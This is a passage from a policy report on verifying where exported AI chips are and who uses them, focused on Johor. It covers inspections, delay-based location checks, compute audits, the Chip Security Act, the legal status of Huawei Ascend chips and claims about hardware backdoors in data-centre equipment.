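| Compute provisioning audits | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive | Yes, unless a reseller or front company hides it |

On-site inspectors compare serial numbers in the hall with a list of the chips that should be there. They can check a random sample instead of every chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing and the inspector picks *n* at random from a large cluster, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is:

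1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a tenth of the chips are missing, checking a sample of 20 gives an 88 percent chance of finding at least one missing, and checking 30 gives a 96 percent chance. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that machines work, examining labels for tampering and verifying the identity of the staff who show inspectors around, to catch replicas like those alleged in the Super Micro case. A powered-on chip can provide stronger proof of its identity with a cryptographic key.

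Video is cheaper but easier to fake. Avellar and Grunewald distinguish fixed cameras, which film a hall continuously, from walkthroughs in which an employee carries a camera and follows an auditor's instructions. The auditor might ask the employee to hold up a code or open a particular rack, because surprise requests would be hard to answer with a recording or an AI-generated feed. Each fixed camera should be in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with it is filmed.

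Nuclear inspectors have used similar cameras. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting facilities in Iraq but failed to detect a secret weapons programme. An inspector who visits only the Johor hall named in the export papers could likewise miss a second warehouse.

In a random return request, the owner receives a chip's serial number and has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a US embassy or a similar office for inspection. Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would be a small burden, because owners already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45 percent were replaced each year. BIS would need a registry of chips and their owners, and the embassy would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a counterfeit.

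Their "high" rating for mail-in inspections seems generous. A flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so meeting a two-day deadline doesn't by itself prove that a chip was in Malaysia when the request arrived. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged these inspections less favourably. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), one of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, said that only physical inspections and delay-based checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough.

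### How delay reveals distance

Delay-based verification relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. Because the signal travels both ways, a reply that arrives within one millisecond must have come from no more than about 100 kilometres away.

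Johor is a few dozen kilometres from Singapore's data centres, while Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from them. For a chip in Shenzhen, a landmark in Singapore would have to wait at least:

2 × 2,600 kilometres ÷ 200 kilometres per millisecond = 26 milliseconds

A reply in three milliseconds would therefore rule out Shenzhen by a wide margin, even allowing for winding cables and the time the chip needs to sign. A reply in 40 milliseconds would be inconclusive, because a slow network in Johor could cause the same delay. The method can prove that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far away.

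*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study of the method by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found it much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to falsify. The imprecision matters little in Johor, but it matters more in places near the Chinese border, such as northern Vietnam, where a regulator would need landmarks close to the chips.

Avellar and Grunewald note that someone could slow the replies to obscure a chip's location, use unusually fast connections to distort an estimate, or take over a landmark. Slowing the replies achieves little if regulators treat an inconclusive result as a reason to visit. A fast connection can distort an estimate that assumes ordinary network speeds, but it can't carry a signal faster than light. A stolen key or a compromised landmark would be more serious, because the measurement depends on the key staying secret and the landmark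 being secure.

A chip can't respond while it is in a crate, so the method misses diversion during shipping until the chip fails to come online at its destination. Someone has to keep a list of the chips that should be responding and follow up on those that aren't, some of which will be broken or waiting for power.

Feldgoise and his colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of delay-based checks with that of physical inspections. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. The researchers still recommend inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. Both methods are meant to detect chips that are in the wrong place, so the simulations don't measure how well either would find a hidden user.

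### Chips in Malaysia, user in China

Chips in Malaysia pass a location check even when their user is in China. INF Tech's racks in Jakarta and ByteDance's in Johor would both pass. Tech Policy Press' opinion article *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location data can't enforce a rule about remote users, but it still matters for smuggling, so the article goes too far in treating this limit as a reason not to track chips.

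Checking who uses the chips starts with the compute provider's customer. Under Avellar and Grunewald's enhanced know-your-customer checks, an exporter would collect a buyer's registration, owners, executives, intended use and server locations, then compare the names with US restriction lists. Compute providers could do the same for the companies that rent from them. Automated services can trace ownership through company registers, but they miss owners who don't appear in their data.

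The Kuala Lumpur company in the hard-drive case had three Malaysian directors, so a reviewer who checked only nationality and restriction lists would probably have approved it. But an independent reviewer who asked who owned its offshore parent would have either found the Chinese developer or received no satisfactory answer.

KYC checks before a sale also go out of date, as in the example of the departing carmaker. C4ADS, the non-profit that traced Megaspeed's imports, calls for "meaningful post-sale end-user verification" for this reason among others. Avellar and Grunewald's closest answer is the compute provisioning audit, which examines how much capacity a cloud company has supplied to each customer. The auditor uses allocation logs, bills and usage records, and calculates:

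Compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a customer ran all 2,048 chips in the Johor cluster for 30 days at 40 percent utilisation, they would perform about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train a sizeable model.

The November rule's threshold, equal to about 758 H100s, applies to the capacity available to Chinese companies rather than the work they do over a month. A customer with 700 H100s for 30 days and another with 1,400 for 15 days can do the same amount of work, but only the second is over the threshold. An audit for the rule would have to record the largest number of chips available to each customer at one time, and each customer's ultimate parent. Avellar and Grunewald wrote before the rule, when there was no remote-access limit for such audits to enforce.

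The operator's meter could help the auditor here. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, the Johor cluster would use about 2.1 million kilowatt-hours in a 30-day month at full load:

2,048 × 1.4 kilowatts × 720 hours ≈ 2.06 million kilowatt-hours

If the hall drew enough power to keep all its chips busy, but the compute provider billed customers for only half the available chip-hours, the provider either used the rest itself or left a customer off its list. Comparing power use with bills would not expose a customer listed under a false name.

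Resellers limit the audit in the same way, because the auditor would also need the reseller's records to find the end user. A user could also divide its work among several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud. These weaknesses help explain the "medium" rating, but the audit is the only one of the ten methods designed to examine who receives computing power after the chips are installed.

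### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already has software that can report where chips are. The company first presented it in 2025 as a way for large cloud companies to manage their machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. The program, now called Fleet Intelligence, monitors the health of chips and uses cryptography to check their integrity. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that it is free and open source.

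Fleet Intelligence was originally optional for customers. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States, so that they could verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia would also continue its own checks at customers' sites.

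The software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time, only about twice as many as Aolani alone expects to have. The requirement should increase that number, but the announcement doesn't specify when the requirement takes effect, whether it applies to chips already sold, or whether a telecoms company such as Indosat counts as a neocloud. It doesn't appear to cover American cloud companies with chips in Johor.

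Richard Rudometkin, an executive at a server company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would gladly adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. He was less happy about the wider new US rules, which he said put honest customers who had already passed background checks through "an entirely new layer of compliance".

Fleet Intelligence could expose chips that leave Johor for China, especially if investigators follow up on those that stop reporting. But it doesn't show Nvidia which company rents the chips. Nvidia will depend on customer checks to keep its separate promise to apply the remote-access rules worldwide. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for cooperation between industry and government (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

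### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

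The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism would have to show reliably, as far as practicable, whether a chip had gone illegally to a destination of concern. Commerce would choose the method, although the bill is often described as a tracking mandate. Software, firmware, hardware or periodic inspections could all qualify.

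Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also considers a year too long. The first objection is sound, and the alleged use of replica servers supports it, but the bill doesn't prevent Commerce from inspecting without notice.

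The bill's passage is tied to that of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported in July 2026 that the Senate version of the NDAA would include the bill. Negotiations were continuing in mid-November, with a final text due in December. The bill does not appear to have become law by December 5.

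A softer amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would have officials study possible mechanisms and their costs before recommending any. Its wording is broader in one respect, because it covers chips "illegally diverted or accessed". "Accessed" could include remote use, which the main requirement in the committee's version of the act doesn't address.

### Security, privacy, cost and trade secrets

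Chip makers first questioned whether the technology would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not confirm the statement or put it in writing. But researchers have built a basic prototype for the H100, and Nvidia now requires some customers to use its own location tool, so feasibility is no longer a strong objection, though reliability across millions of chips is less certain.

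Security is a more serious concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that compulsory location features could weaken the systems that use the chips. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) makes this argument in more detail. Delay-based checks would use a chip's trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps data safe even from the server's own operating system. R Street argues that connecting this area to a network would defeat its purpose. It adds that attackers could target the landmark servers. CSET estimates that a worldwide system would need between 39 and 500 of these servers.

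Supporters can respond that chips already use this protected area to prove their identity to outsiders, so a signed reply is not an entirely new kind of communication. Avellar and Grunewald propose limiting the location function's connection to the rest of the chip. R Street is right that a flaw in shared firmware could affect many chips at once, but it hasn't shown that a narrow signing function would make the protection worthless.

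A location check that times a chip's reply doesn't give anyone the power to switch the chip off. A government could demand that power later, but it would need a different function. Critics still sometimes treat location checks as a step towards remote shutdown, and Chinese authorities share that fear. In August 2025 Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

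The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says that delay-based checks do not enable government surveillance. This is convincing for the content of a customer's work, since a check shows only that a particular chip is within a certain distance of the landmark. But frequent checks could reveal how many chips a company has and when it switches them on, which a competitor would like to know. Checking once a week and limiting who sees the results would reduce this risk.

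The direct cost of delay-based checks is small. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Spread over a million chips, the running cost would be at most $12.50 per chip each year, for hardware that costs tens of thousands of dollars. Physical inspections cost far more per chip checked, and the owner has to provide staff to accompany the inspectors.

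Trade secrets are a bigger problem for the checks that could find a hidden user. A provisioning audit would show a cloud company's customers, how much each one uses and perhaps what it pays. A large customer's usage can also reveal that it is training a new model. Avellar and Grunewald would limit the audits to heavy users in high-risk places. An independent auditor could also give BIS only the names and capacity of customers that might need a licence. This would keep prices and most other commercial information confidential, but BIS would have to trust the auditor's judgement about which customers to report.

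The Action Fund also argues that verification would let the United States approve more exports, because BIS would no longer have to choose between broad restrictions and widespread smuggling. That is plausible for a Malaysian bank that wants chips for its own use, but less convincing for a cloud company, because proof that its chips are in Johor doesn't show who rents them.

### Who would do the checking

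Feldgoise told Tavenner that BIS finds diversion through trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and visits abroad. These methods have led to several prosecutions, and Commerce's monitoring of sales led it to investigate Megaspeed in 2024. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* therefore exaggerates when it says that BIS's "extremely constrained resources" have made a crackdown almost impossible. But a researcher quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* said the agency had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

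The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027. That is about a tenth of the value of the Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed alone imported, and the money must also pay for controls on many other goods. Avellar and Grunewald think it would not fully close the gap, which they attribute partly to outdated technology.

Staff shortages affect licensing too. CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) summarises an April Bloomberg article on how the shortages could slow American chip exports. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* points out that more licensed trade means more conditions to monitor. The November rule has since given BIS more applications to read and more sites to check.

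Avellar and Grunewald would have exporters and BIS-accredited private auditors do much of the work. An online system would compare their reports with shipping records. Neither the accreditation scheme nor the online system exists yet. Private auditors could visit many more halls than BIS can, but a company that pays for its own audit may look for a lenient auditor. BIS would have to repeat some audits and withdraw accreditation from auditors that missed obvious problems.

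## Chinese-made chips and equipment in international facilities

A company can rent computing power from a local cloud brand without knowing that Huawei made the chips. In that case, the manufacturer is hidden rather than the user. US rules on Nvidia chips depend mostly on who receives and uses them, but BIS presumes that Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators are themselves the product of an export violation. Even a Malaysian bank that uses one in Kuala Lumpur may therefore be breaking US law.

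### How the maker drops out of sight

A data hall contains equipment from many manufacturers, and Chinese companies compete in nearly every category, including AI chips, servers, network switches, cooling controls and uninterruptible power supplies (UPS, the battery units that supply power until the generators start). The term "Chinese equipment" is unclear unless it specifies which part is Chinese, because one machine can combine parts from different countries. For example, a Chinese server can hold Nvidia chips, and an American server can contain circuit boards from a Chinese factory.

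Suppose a Malaysian cloud company rents a cage in a Johor data centre and installs Ascend servers. It loads an openly available language model onto them and sells access over the internet under its own name. The contract, the bill and the web address all carry the Malaysian brand, and the data centre's operator bills only for space and power. How much customers can learn about the hardware depends on the type of service they rent.

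| What the customer rents | Does it learn who made the AI chips? |
|---|---|
| A finished model, reached through a website or a program | Only if the provider tells it |
| A platform for training its own models | Usually, because Ascend chips need different software from Nvidia's |
| Whole servers, over a network | Yes, because the servers need the chip maker's drivers |

These customers would not normally learn who made the switches or the UPS. Few cloud companies anywhere list the makers of their power equipment, so the omission is rarely deliberate concealment, though it becomes deception if a customer asks and the provider lies.

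### Why using an Ascend chip may break US law

BIS issued its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* on May 13, 2025. The guidance applies General Prohibition Ten, which bans dealing with items connected with a known export violation, to any chip that meets the 3A090 limits and comes from a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country. It names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples.

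US law can apply to a chip that Huawei designed and a Chinese factory made because the EAR cover some foreign goods produced with American technology. BIS reasons as follows:

1. Huawei probably designed the chip with American software, or the factory probably made it on machines that derive from American technology.
2. Huawei needed a US licence to send the design files to the factory, even within China.
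3. The factory needed another licence to send the finished chips back.
4. Huawei's place on the Entity List could trigger a licence requirement of its own.

If nobody obtained these licences, the violation happened before the chip left China, and the chip remains in violation wherever it goes. There is physical evidence of a related violation in at least one case. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a component from TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that was not allowed to supply Huawei with such chips.

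The guidance refers to a "high probability" that the chips required a licence, a phrase that is also part of the EAR's knowledge standard. A company that has read the guidance will therefore find it hard to claim it did not know. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) therefore treats the guidance as a notice to companies in the United States and abroad. But BIS only presumes that the chips required a licence, and a buyer can try to rebut this by getting its supplier to confirm that both transfers, of the design files and of the finished chips, had US authorisation. Huawei seems unlikely to have documents showing this.

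A colocation operator runs a greater legal risk with these servers than with Nvidia servers. Knowing that a Chinese company used lawfully bought Nvidia chips was not a breach in itself. But a technician who unpacks a server labelled "Ascend 910C" already knows the fact that triggers the presumption, and the forbidden acts include storing and servicing the machine. An owner who provides only a powered shell and never enters the hall runs less risk.

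The one exception is that BIS will not take action against anyone who obtains such a chip solely for technical analysis, including destructive testing.

### The change of wording

The Commerce Department's original announcement went further than the guidance. It said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. Within days the department had changed this to a warning about "the risks of using PRC advanced computing ICs", as The Japan Times reported. ("PRC" is the People's Republic of China, and "ICs" are integrated circuits, or chips.)

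China's Commerce Ministry replied that the language had changed but the substance had not, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). That is largely true of the guidance itself, which still threatens companies abroad with fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges. But the revision matters to a foreign buyer, because an agency that says a chip may be illegal still has to show that the buyer's particular chip was illegal.

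Beijing also threatened legal consequences for "any organization or individual" that helped carry out the US measures (Lim 2025, *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips*). An operator with customers in both countries could therefore face penalties from Washington for hosting Ascend servers and from Beijing for refusing to host them.

### Malaysia's announcement and retraction

Malaysia faced this problem within a week. On May 19, 2025, Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching said in a speech that no other country had yet switched on Ascend servers for nationwide use and that Malaysia would be the first. According to her prepared remarks, which Bloomberg reviewed and the Taipei Times (2025) reported, the country was to install 3,000 of the Huawei units by 2026.

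The system that went live was far smaller. Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia's MITI says govt not involved in AI project* describes a cloud service that the company Skyvast runs on eight Ascend accelerators, about one server's worth. Skyvast and a Chinese firm, Leadyo, planned the other 3,000.

The next day David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, shared reports of the speech as a reason for repealing the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had limited many countries' access to American chips. Teo's ministry then withdrew the remarks without explanation. On May 21 the trade ministry said that the government had not developed, endorsed or coordinated the project.

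Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none. Yet in April, Huawei's Malaysian unit had signed a memorandum of understanding with Skyvast to promote a "sovereign AI cloud" using Ascend chips, and Malaysia's digital ministry had announced the agreement. These statements can all be true, since Huawei could have lent the eight accelerators or Leadyo could have bought them in China. Teo may also have described hardware that wasn't there. No public record shows where the eight chips came from or what happened to them.

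Skyvast is a good example of foreign hardware under a local name, although both partners had publicly advertised the Huawei connection a month earlier. A customer who signed up after the retraction would have had much more trouble finding out what hardware the service ran on. Developing Telecoms could not establish whether Skyvast was going ahead with other chips.

### Ascend systems abroad in 2026

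Huawei has since tried to sell Ascend chips in several regions, with little confirmed success. In June 2026, its Latin American cloud chief said the company was considering deploying them there (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

The most detailed proposal was for Egypt. In August, Huawei offered the government 1,408 chips from its newer Ascend 950 series for training models and 600 chips, either 950s or older 910Bs, for running them. Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, relays Bloomberg's account of the bid and notes that the deal would have been the first confirmed export of Ascend chips. Huawei had sought foreign buyers for over a year without completing a sale.

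Stan puts the whole order at the capability of a few hundred top Nvidia processors. Huawei's published figures support this. It advertises the 950 at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 8,000. If all the chips were 950s:

2,008 × 8,000 ≈ 16.1 million TPP

16.1 million ÷ 40,000 ≈ 400 chips of the kind in Nvidia's GB200 racks

That is fewer than six racks. The calculation also puts the 950 well above the 3A090 limit of 4,800, so the guidance covers it even though BIS didn't name it.

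The US State Department began to assemble a bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft to rival Huawei's. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) reports that Egypt announced a 200-megawatt, $1 billion data centre using Nvidia technology soon after Xi Jinping's visit to Cairo in September. It is unclear whether Huawei's smaller bid has formally ended.

Malaysia's government considered Huawei chips again in the same month. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government was leaning towards the Ascend 910C for a 2-billion-ringgit project to keep national data under its own control, though it had signed nothing. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* reports that the state-linked company Telekom Malaysia would manage the system. The 910C is one of the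 three chips that BIS had named, so a foreign government would have been openly testing the guidance by using it.

The US responded with diplomacy rather than a penalty. In late October, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim to ask that American companies be included in the AI project. Malaysia is now preparing two systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report of December 9. If the Chinese system uses the 910C, BIS will have to decide whether to act against a government that has just agreed to include American suppliers.

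Huawei can also serve foreign customers without exporting chips. In November, a $150 million (approximate cost) cluster of Ascend 950DT chips intended for customers abroad began operating in a coastal city in southern China, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 service to overseas customers on November 30 (TechNode, *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets*, 2026). The launch is therefore not evidence that any of the chips have left China.

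This reverses the arrangement in which ByteDance rents Nvidia chips in Johor. A reseller in Jakarta could sell the Huawei service under its own brand, and its customers' data would go to China without their knowledge. It is unsettled whether such a customer "uses" the chips under General Prohibition Ten. BIS long treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR, but the prohibition covers use as well as export, and the guidance mentions use repeatedly.

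### What a backdoor is and where one could sit

Buyers of Chinese hardware also worry about security, including backdoors, which are hidden means of entering or controlling a device. A backdoor can be a physical part, an alteration to a chip's circuits, or a few lines of code in the firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs the device.

| Where it could sit | What it might do | Why it is hard to find |
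|---|---|---|
| Circuits inside a chip | Disable the chip or weaken its protections | A full examination destroys the chip |
| An extra part on a circuit board | Interfere with how the server starts or takes commands | It can resemble an ordinary component |
| Firmware, including that of the chip used to manage a server remotely | Give an outsider control beneath the operating system | An update can add it after an inspection |
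| A network switch | Copy or redirect traffic | It can look like a normal management function |
| Power or cooling equipment | Shut down a hall | Manufacturers often have remote access for maintenance anyway |

The risk from a Chinese-made component depends on where it sits in the facility. An uninterruptible power supply can shut down the servers running an AI model but can't read the model itself. A network switch can copy all the traffic that passes through it, though encryption makes most of the copies useless. Stealing data also requires getting it out of the facility, which gives a careful tenant a chance to notice unexpected traffic. Sabotage may require only a single incoming command, so a device meant for it could work normally for years.

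Size is part of the difficulty. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a proposal for licensing circuits that would stop an AI chip once it had used up its permitted amount of computing. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion:

40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 1 in 2 million

The proposal is for an openly declared feature, and nobody has shown a working prototype. But a hidden circuit could presumably be as small.

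Sampling works well when a tenth of the chips in a hall are missing, but it doesn't help much against a targeted attack. If an attacker has altered one board in a thousand, an inspector who takes apart 20 boards has about a 2 percent chance of finding an altered one. The attacker may also have sent the altered boards to a single customer, in which case everyone else's inspections would find nothing.

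Access to the source code doesn't settle the matter either. From 2010, Britain had a centre where security staff examined Huawei's telecoms equipment with the company's cooperation. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects and said it could give only limited assurance about the risks. Staff had difficulty confirming that the code they had reviewed was the code running in the products. British officials attributed the defects to poor engineering, not to interference by the Chinese state.

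An attacker can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a deliberate backdoor, so a buyer has to fix both, but only the backdoor is evidence of the manufacturer's intentions. To show that an implant exists, someone has to produce the device and demonstrate what it does. Many public claims about backdoors lack that evidence.

### The Super Micro report of 2018

The best-known claim of a hardware implant appeared in *The Big Hack*, which Bloomberg Businessweek published in October 2018. It reported that Chinese military operatives had arranged for tiny chips to be added to server boards at factories in China supplying the server maker Super Micro. The boards had allegedly reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed people.

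Apple, Amazon and Super Micro denied the story in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' statements. An outside investigations firm tested a sample of Super Micro's boards, including types sold to Apple and Amazon, and reported no malicious hardware. Super Micro paid for the tests, and testing a sample can't rule out an implant on a handful of boards.

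Bloomberg stood by the report and published a longer one in 2021, which cited more sources and claimed that firmware had been altered as well as chips added. Super Micro rejected that one too. Nobody has publicly produced one of the boards since 2018. This counts heavily against the story as Bloomberg told it, because almost 30 companies allegedly had the boards and security staff would have had strong reason to keep one.

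Apple acknowledged finding an infected driver (a small program that operates a piece of hardware) on one Super Micro server in a laboratory in 2016. It concluded that this was an accident, not an attack aimed at Apple. The allegation of an implanted chip remains unproven. Such an attack is technically possible, but the dispute has always been about whether it happened.

### Radios in Chinese inverters

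Reuters reported in May 2025 that US experts who take apart equipment connected to the power grid had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese solar inverters, and similar devices in some batteries. Inverters turn the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. The story relied on two unnamed people, who did not name the manufacturers or say how many units the experts had examined.

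An undocumented radio in an inverter would be physical evidence of a security risk, because it could bypass the buyer's firewall without the buyer knowing it was there. It wouldn't prove that anyone had installed a backdoor. Manufacturers routinely fit inverters with radios for monitoring and updates, and a factory may put the same board in several models without correcting the manuals. The US Department of Energy said that such functions might have been included without malicious intent, but that buyers needed to know about them. China's embassy in Washington objected to what it called a distortion of China's achievements in infrastructure.

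Inverters can, however, be disabled remotely without a secret radio. In November 2024, someone in China disabled inverters belonging to users in the United States and elsewhere, apparently because of a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. For a data centre, the documented remote connection on a Chinese UPS or battery system may therefore be a more immediate risk than an undocumented one. The reported radios were in solar and battery equipment, and Reuters did not place any of them in a data hall.

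### China's accusation against Nvidia

Chinese officials have similar fears about American hardware. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its made-for-China H20 chip. The US government had agreed two weeks earlier to let Nvidia resume sales of the chip.

The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and said unnamed American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence from chips, firmware or tests. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor for remote access or control.

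A proposal to require tracking in future chips is not evidence that chips already sold have a shutdown function. Ansari's survey also weakens the claim that the technology was mature, since it finds that on-chip metering and hardware enforcement still need research. It does not quite refute the claim, because the mechanisms in the survey have to resist tampering by the chip's owner, and a crude hidden off-switch would be easier to build.

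Nvidia can't prove that no such switch exists, for the same reasons that Huawei can't. But Chinese companies had bought over a million H20s, and Chinese laboratories had the skill and motive to examine them, yet no one has published evidence of a switch. Chinese officials reportedly urged companies to avoid the H20 in the weeks after the summons, which would have helped domestic chip makers whether or not the officials believed the accusation. On the public evidence, the H20 backdoor is a suspicion, and a weaker one than in the inverter case, where someone reported finding a part.

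### US limits on Chinese equipment

The United States has restricted some Chinese equipment at home without requiring proof of an implant. A 2018 law bars federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, and from contracting with companies that rely on it. Since November 2022 the Federal Communications Commission has refused to authorise new telecoms equipment from the two companies for sale.

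Shah and Feldman recount how in 2024 the US government closed a Chinese-owned data centre near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. The site was a cryptocurrency mine, and the presidential order against it cited foreign-made equipment that could be used for spying. The government did not announce finding any spying device.

None of these measures covers Chinese equipment in commercial data centres generally. The Commerce Department drafted a measure to restrict sales of this equipment for American data centres, using its powers over information and communications technology from foreign adversaries, but the administration shelved it in early 2026. *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*, a Reuters story carried by The Standard, reports that the administration also shelved proposed limits on routers made by TP-Link, a Californian company spun off from a Chinese firm,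 and a ban on China Telecom's US operations.

The reason appears to have been the trade truce of October 2025, under which China delayed restrictions on exports of rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers need. Two of Reuters' sources said leaders then told the office responsible for foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia". The Commerce Department said it was using its powers against such risks. As of September 2026, the draft had not taken effect.

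David Feith, who served in both Trump administrations, warned that American data centres could become "remotely controlled islands of Chinese digital sovereignty". His warning goes well beyond the public evidence. But if a government waits for proof of an implant, it might not get that proof until someone has used the implant, and replacing equipment in a running data centre is much harder than choosing another supplier at the start. The case for restricting Chinese-made equipment is strongest where the equipment can stop a whole hall and accepts commands from its manufacturer, and weak for items such as metal racks and cable trays.

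Even if Commerce revived the draft, it would not apply in Johor. The guidance on General Prohibition Ten applies to foreign data centres, but it covers only advanced chips and the servers that contain them, not an ordinary Chinese switch or UPS. An American tenant in Johor that wants to avoid such equipment has to negotiate with the operator. Before signing, it can ask for a list of equipment manufacturers and a lease term that cuts off the manufacturers' remote connections except during supervised maintenance.

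## Access by neighbours, technicians and remote administrators

Even a tenant that chooses all its own hardware does not choose everyone who can get near it or log in to it. Other tenants use the same corridors, the operator's staff hold keys to the room, and support engineers may log in from another continent.

| Who | What they can reach | What normally stops them | Where that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
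| Other tenants | Shared corridors and, in retail space, the same room | Locked cabinets and cages, cameras, door logs | Someone leaves a cage open, or nobody reviews the recordings |
| The operator's staff | Every room, the power supply and, for remote-hands jobs, the servers | Background checks, work tickets, door logs | The operator keeps the logs, and a genuine ticket can cover extra work |
| Contractors | The area where they are working, often for hours | Identity checks and escorts | The escort may not know what a normal repair looks like |
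| Equipment vendors | The software that runs their power, cooling or server equipment | Passwords and supervised connections | A connection stays open permanently, or nobody fixes a known flaw |
| The compute provider's administrators | The servers themselves, over a network | Contracts, access records, confidential computing | The provider controls the records and often the hardware |
| Governments | Whatever the companies and people under their authority can reach | Courts and national borders | An order may be secret, so the tenant never hears of it |

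Physical access to a server is separate from administrative access. A technician can pull out a drive, but it is useless to a thief if the tenant has encrypted it. An administrator can copy a model without entering the cage. A compute provider often has both kinds of access because it owns and runs the servers, so it is better placed than a neighbouring tenant to copy a customer's work, though it would put its business at risk by doing so.

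Outsiders have many legitimate reasons to come near the equipment, including what Greenberg Traurig lists as installation, repair, site visits and government inspections. Chips rarely need replacing. At the replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year found at an American supercomputing centre, the 2,048-chip Johor cluster would need about nine new chips annually. But fans, cables and power supplies also fail, and each repair brings someone to the rack.

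### Chinese tenants beside American ones

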